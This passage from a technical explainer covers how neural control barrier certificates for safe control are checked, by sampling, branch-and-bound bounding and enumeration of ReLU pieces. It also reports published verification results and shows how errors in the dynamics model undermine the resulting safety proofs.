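In one of the methods Liu and colleagues compared, a failed search can itself cause an accident. Model predictive control should in theory keep every run inside its safe region, but it kept only 99.06 to 99.54% of runs there. They explain that the solver sometimes fails to find a plan that exists and returns an unsafe input as if there were none.

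### A perfect score on an invalid certificate

If all 10,000 sampled states had passed, a failing share of up to 0.03% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The failing share can even be exactly zero in an invalid certificate. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables, x and y, and an input u:

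ẋ = x + u and ẏ = 5y − x

The candidate function is h = 1 − |x| − |y|, which four ReLU units can represent. C is then a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

In their example the input is unlimited, but the same problem arises if u is limited to between −10 and 10. On all four edges, except at the corners, some allowed input makes h rise at a rate of at least 5, so U is at most −5. Random boundary states will almost never land exactly on a corner, so the certificate scores 100%. A gradient climb finds a worst value of about −5, which looks like a comfortable margin.

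The failure is at the top corner, (0, 1). To keep h from falling, u must be at most about −5 on the edge just to the right of the corner and at least about 5 on the edge just to the left, and no single input satisfies both. At the corner, y rises at a rate of 5 whatever the input is, so the machine leaves C. From any state in C with y above 0.2, y keeps growing until the machine is outside C. These states and their mirror images below the x-axis make up 64% of the diamond.

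### Bounding U over a cell

A verifier covers the states that a search misses by working with whole sets of states. It divides the region into cells, usually boxes, and computes an upper bound on U for each cell. If the bound is at most 0, every state in the cell passes. If it is positive, the cell may contain a violation or the bound may just be loose, so the verifier splits the cell and tries again, a method called branch and bound.

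With h(s) = 1 − s² again and the motion f(s) = 2.5s(1 − s²), the certificate is valid and the largest U in C is −0.074. For the cell from s = 0.5 to 0.6, a simple bound uses the largest possible value of each factor. Since s is at most 0.6 and 1 − s² is at most 0.75, the next state is at most 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.125, and U is at most 0.27. This bound doesn't show that U is negative throughout the cell. It is loose because no single s makes both factors as large as assumed.

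Narrower cells reduce this error. If the verifier cuts the cell into four, the two on the left pass and the two on the right narrowly fail. Halving the two that fail gives four cells that all pass. The six passing cells cover every state between 0.5 and 0.6, so the condition holds for all of them.

The smaller the margin by which a certificate is valid, the finer the cells must be. If the factor 2.5 becomes 2.59, the certificate is still valid, but the largest U is only −0.006. Cells near the peak must then be narrower than about 0.0018, roughly a twelfth of the previous width. Training to a stricter margin, as Zhao and colleagues did after their solver rejected a candidate, therefore also reduces the computation needed for the proof. The reduction grows with the number of state variables, because halving every side of a cell produces 2 cells with one variable and 1,024 with ten.

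A verifier can also test individual states as it goes. If it finds a state in C where U is positive, that state is a counterexample and the computation ends. Until then, the true maximum lies between the highest value found and the highest bound over the remaining cells. The verifier can discard a cell if it can show that h is negative throughout.

Training can use the same kind of bounds, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues do. A certificate that reaches zero loss then needs no separate verification.

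### Checking every linear piece

If h is a ReLU network, a verifier can avoid part of this looseness. On each linear piece of the network, the gradient of h is a constant vector w. In continuous time, with the policy fixed, h changes at the rate w · f(s), where f(s) is the velocity at s. The verifier has to show that this rate is never negative on the part of the boundary that crosses the piece. If f is also linear, finding the lowest rate there is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

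Zhang and colleagues first lay a grid of cells over the state space and use bounds on h to discard the cells that the boundary cannot cross. In each remaining cell, they work out which ReLU units might switch on or off and use linear programs to find which combinations actually occur on the boundary. Finally, they solve an optimisation problem for each piece and for each place where pieces meet. This last step catches failures like the one at the corner of the diamond.

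There can be very many such places, since n pieces meeting at a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proves that for a fixed closed loop, checking the pieces themselves is enough. In a fixed loop the machine has only one velocity at each state, and if that velocity satisfies the condition for every piece meeting there, the machine stays inside. The diamond needs the extra check because its controller has to choose an input, and the inputs that suit one edge don't suit the other.

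Ren and colleagues also avoid the grid. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and halve the segment between them repeatedly to find a piece that the boundary crosses.
2. Look for the faces of that piece where the boundary passes into a neighbouring piece, and add the neighbour to a list.
3. Repeat this for each new piece until the list stops growing.
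4. On each piece, minimise the rate at which h changes along the boundary.

For nonlinear motion, the minimisation in the last step can again stop at a local optimum, so Ren and colleagues use it only to refute certificates. A negative rate on any piece makes the certificate invalid. If the search finds none, they pass the problem to dReal, a solver that can prove that no state has a negative rate. When dReal cannot prove this, its answer may be due to its numerical tolerance, so the result remains open.

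The walk from piece to piece covers one connected part of the boundary. In continuous time, this is enough if that part encloses the starting states.

### What the verifiers found

Ren and colleagues tried their method on 24 barrier certificates for systems with two to six state variables. It proved 17 and refuted 7, in times from 4 seconds to 8.6 hours. These are eight of the results for networks with two hidden layers:

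| System | State variables | Units per layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 20 seconds | proved |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 | 13 minutes | refuted |
| Complex | 3 | 64 | 8 minutes | refuted |
| Complex | 3 | 96 | 5.5 hours | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 12 | 55 seconds | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 | 6.3 hours | refuted |
| Decay | 6 | 8 | 6 minutes | proved |
| Decay | 6 | 12 | 8.6 hours | refuted |

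With six state variables, increasing the network width from 8 units to 12 made the computation take about 90 times longer, and these networks are tiny by machine learning standards. The 7 refutations in 24 show that learned certificates can be invalid, but the experiment tested the verifier, so the proportion is weak evidence about any particular training method.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with their certificates, most of which they trained by penalising violations at sampled states. Every fully trained certificate passed. Two whose training they stopped after three and five rounds failed because their regions overlapped the unsafe set. The largest test, which had six state variables and modelled one spacecraft approaching another, involved 207,405 pieces and took 3.9 hours. They found that the number of state variables affected the amount of computation more than anything else.

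Whether a state is a counterexample may depend on which claim the certificate makes. In one of their results, for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, dReal rejected a function h because the ordinary controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30 at one state. With zero input, h would have risen there at a rate of 0.0095. The function was therefore invalid as a barrier certificate for that controller but valid as a control barrier function, because a safety filter would have replaced the controller's input.

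The best evidence that training by adversarial search can produce a valid certificate comes from work on Lyapunov functions. Yang and colleagues trained their controller for a quadrotor with six state variables on the states that a gradient search found, and a verifier then accepted it. The search alone cannot show that a certificate is valid.

The two original certificates are harder to verify. Liu and colleagues' function uses smooth tanh units, so it has no linear pieces to enumerate, and they have already refuted it with their own search. Luo and Ma's h is a ReLU network with two layers of 256 units, but their U also depends on five dynamics networks, each with four layers of 400 smooth units. Their system also moves in discrete steps, so a verifier would have to cover all of C, not just its boundary. Methods that bound U over cells can in principle handle smooth units, but the examples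 above took hours with far smaller networks.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

When a verifier rejects a certificate, it can return the state where the condition fails, and training can use that state like any other counterexample. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. Their training starts from random sample states. After each pass through the data, if the function separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones, the verifier checks it and adds any counterexample to the training set. They trained networks of four sizes on two systems, running each combination three times for at most 50 passes.

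| System | Certified without the verifier's counterexamples | Certified with them |
|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2 state variables) | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| hi-ord8 (8 state variables) | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, every fully trained certificate passed, which suggests that results without a verifier depend heavily on the method and length of training. The eight-variable system is easier than it sounds, because its motion is linear and it has no inputs.

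The comparison does not show that a verifier finds better counterexamples than gradient search, since the runs without the verifier's counterexamples used no search at all. The comparison of enumeration with uniform sampling on a robot arm has the same limitation. A designer would probably do best to combine gradient search with a verifier. Gradient search finds counterexamples with little compute while they are common. Once it finds none, the verifier is worth the compute it takes, because only the verifier can find counterexamples the search missed or prove that none remain.

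SEEV also trains the network to be easier to verify. A verifier has to check every linear piece that the boundary crosses, so the training loss adds a penalty when nearby boundary states have different sets of active ReLU units. For the spacecraft, using a network with four layers of 8 units, this reduced the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate still covered as much of the safe region. With the verifier's other improvements, the longest check reported for the eight-variable system took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours.

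### When the model is wrong

A verifier's proof applies only to the model it was given. For the car approaching a wall, no search or verifier will find a counterexample to h = d − v²/12 as long as the model's brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second each second. Suppose the road is wet and the real brakes slow it by only 4. At 12 metres per second and 12 metres from the wall, the car is on the boundary of C, and the filter applies full braking. The car needs 18 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

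Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on their quadcopter. They changed its moments of inertia (how strongly the machine resists being turned) in the simulator but kept the certificate and the filter, which assumed the original values.

| True inertia relative to the model | Runs that left C |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34% |
| 1 | 0.38% |
| 1.25 | 0.80% |
| 1.5 | 2.49% |
| 2 | 10.82% |
| 5 | 46.67% |

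A heavier machine responds more slowly than the model predicts, so the filter intervenes too late. A search over states would give the same result for every row, because it would use the model's inertia each time. Random disturbances had a similar effect, with 0.58% of runs leaving C at a noise variance of 1 and 14.16% at a variance of 10.

A designer can guard against a known kind of error by searching over it too. If the brakes may slow the car by anything from 4 to 6, the designer can add the braking rate as a variable and search for the worst combination of state and rate. The search would immediately reject h = d − v²/12 and accept h = d − v²/8, which is based on the weakest brakes. The resulting region is smaller, since a car at 12 metres per second now has to stay 18 metres from the wall instead of 12. But this only covers errors that the designer has thought of and bounded correctly.

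With a learned model, even the size of the error is uncertain. Luo and Ma measure their model's uncertainty at a state by the largest distance between the predictions of any two of its five networks. But all five networks can make the same wrong prediction, in which case the measured uncertainty is zero and searching over states and predictions cannot reveal the error.

Only data from the machine can show how often the true next state lies outside C when all five predictions lie inside it. If a designer records 1,000 independent steps of this kind and the true next state is never outside C, the rate is below about 0.3% per step, at 95% confidence, for states like those in the sample. That is still a weak assurance over a long run. An episode of Move lasts 1,000 steps, so at 0.3% per step the machine would leave C at least once in 95% of episodes.

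Luo and Ma kept to systems with at most four state variables partly for this reason. They observed that as the number of variables grows, it becomes harder to learn a model that is accurate and calibrated, even on the kind of data it was trained on. They suspect that larger systems will need either better models or an algorithm less sensitive to model errors.
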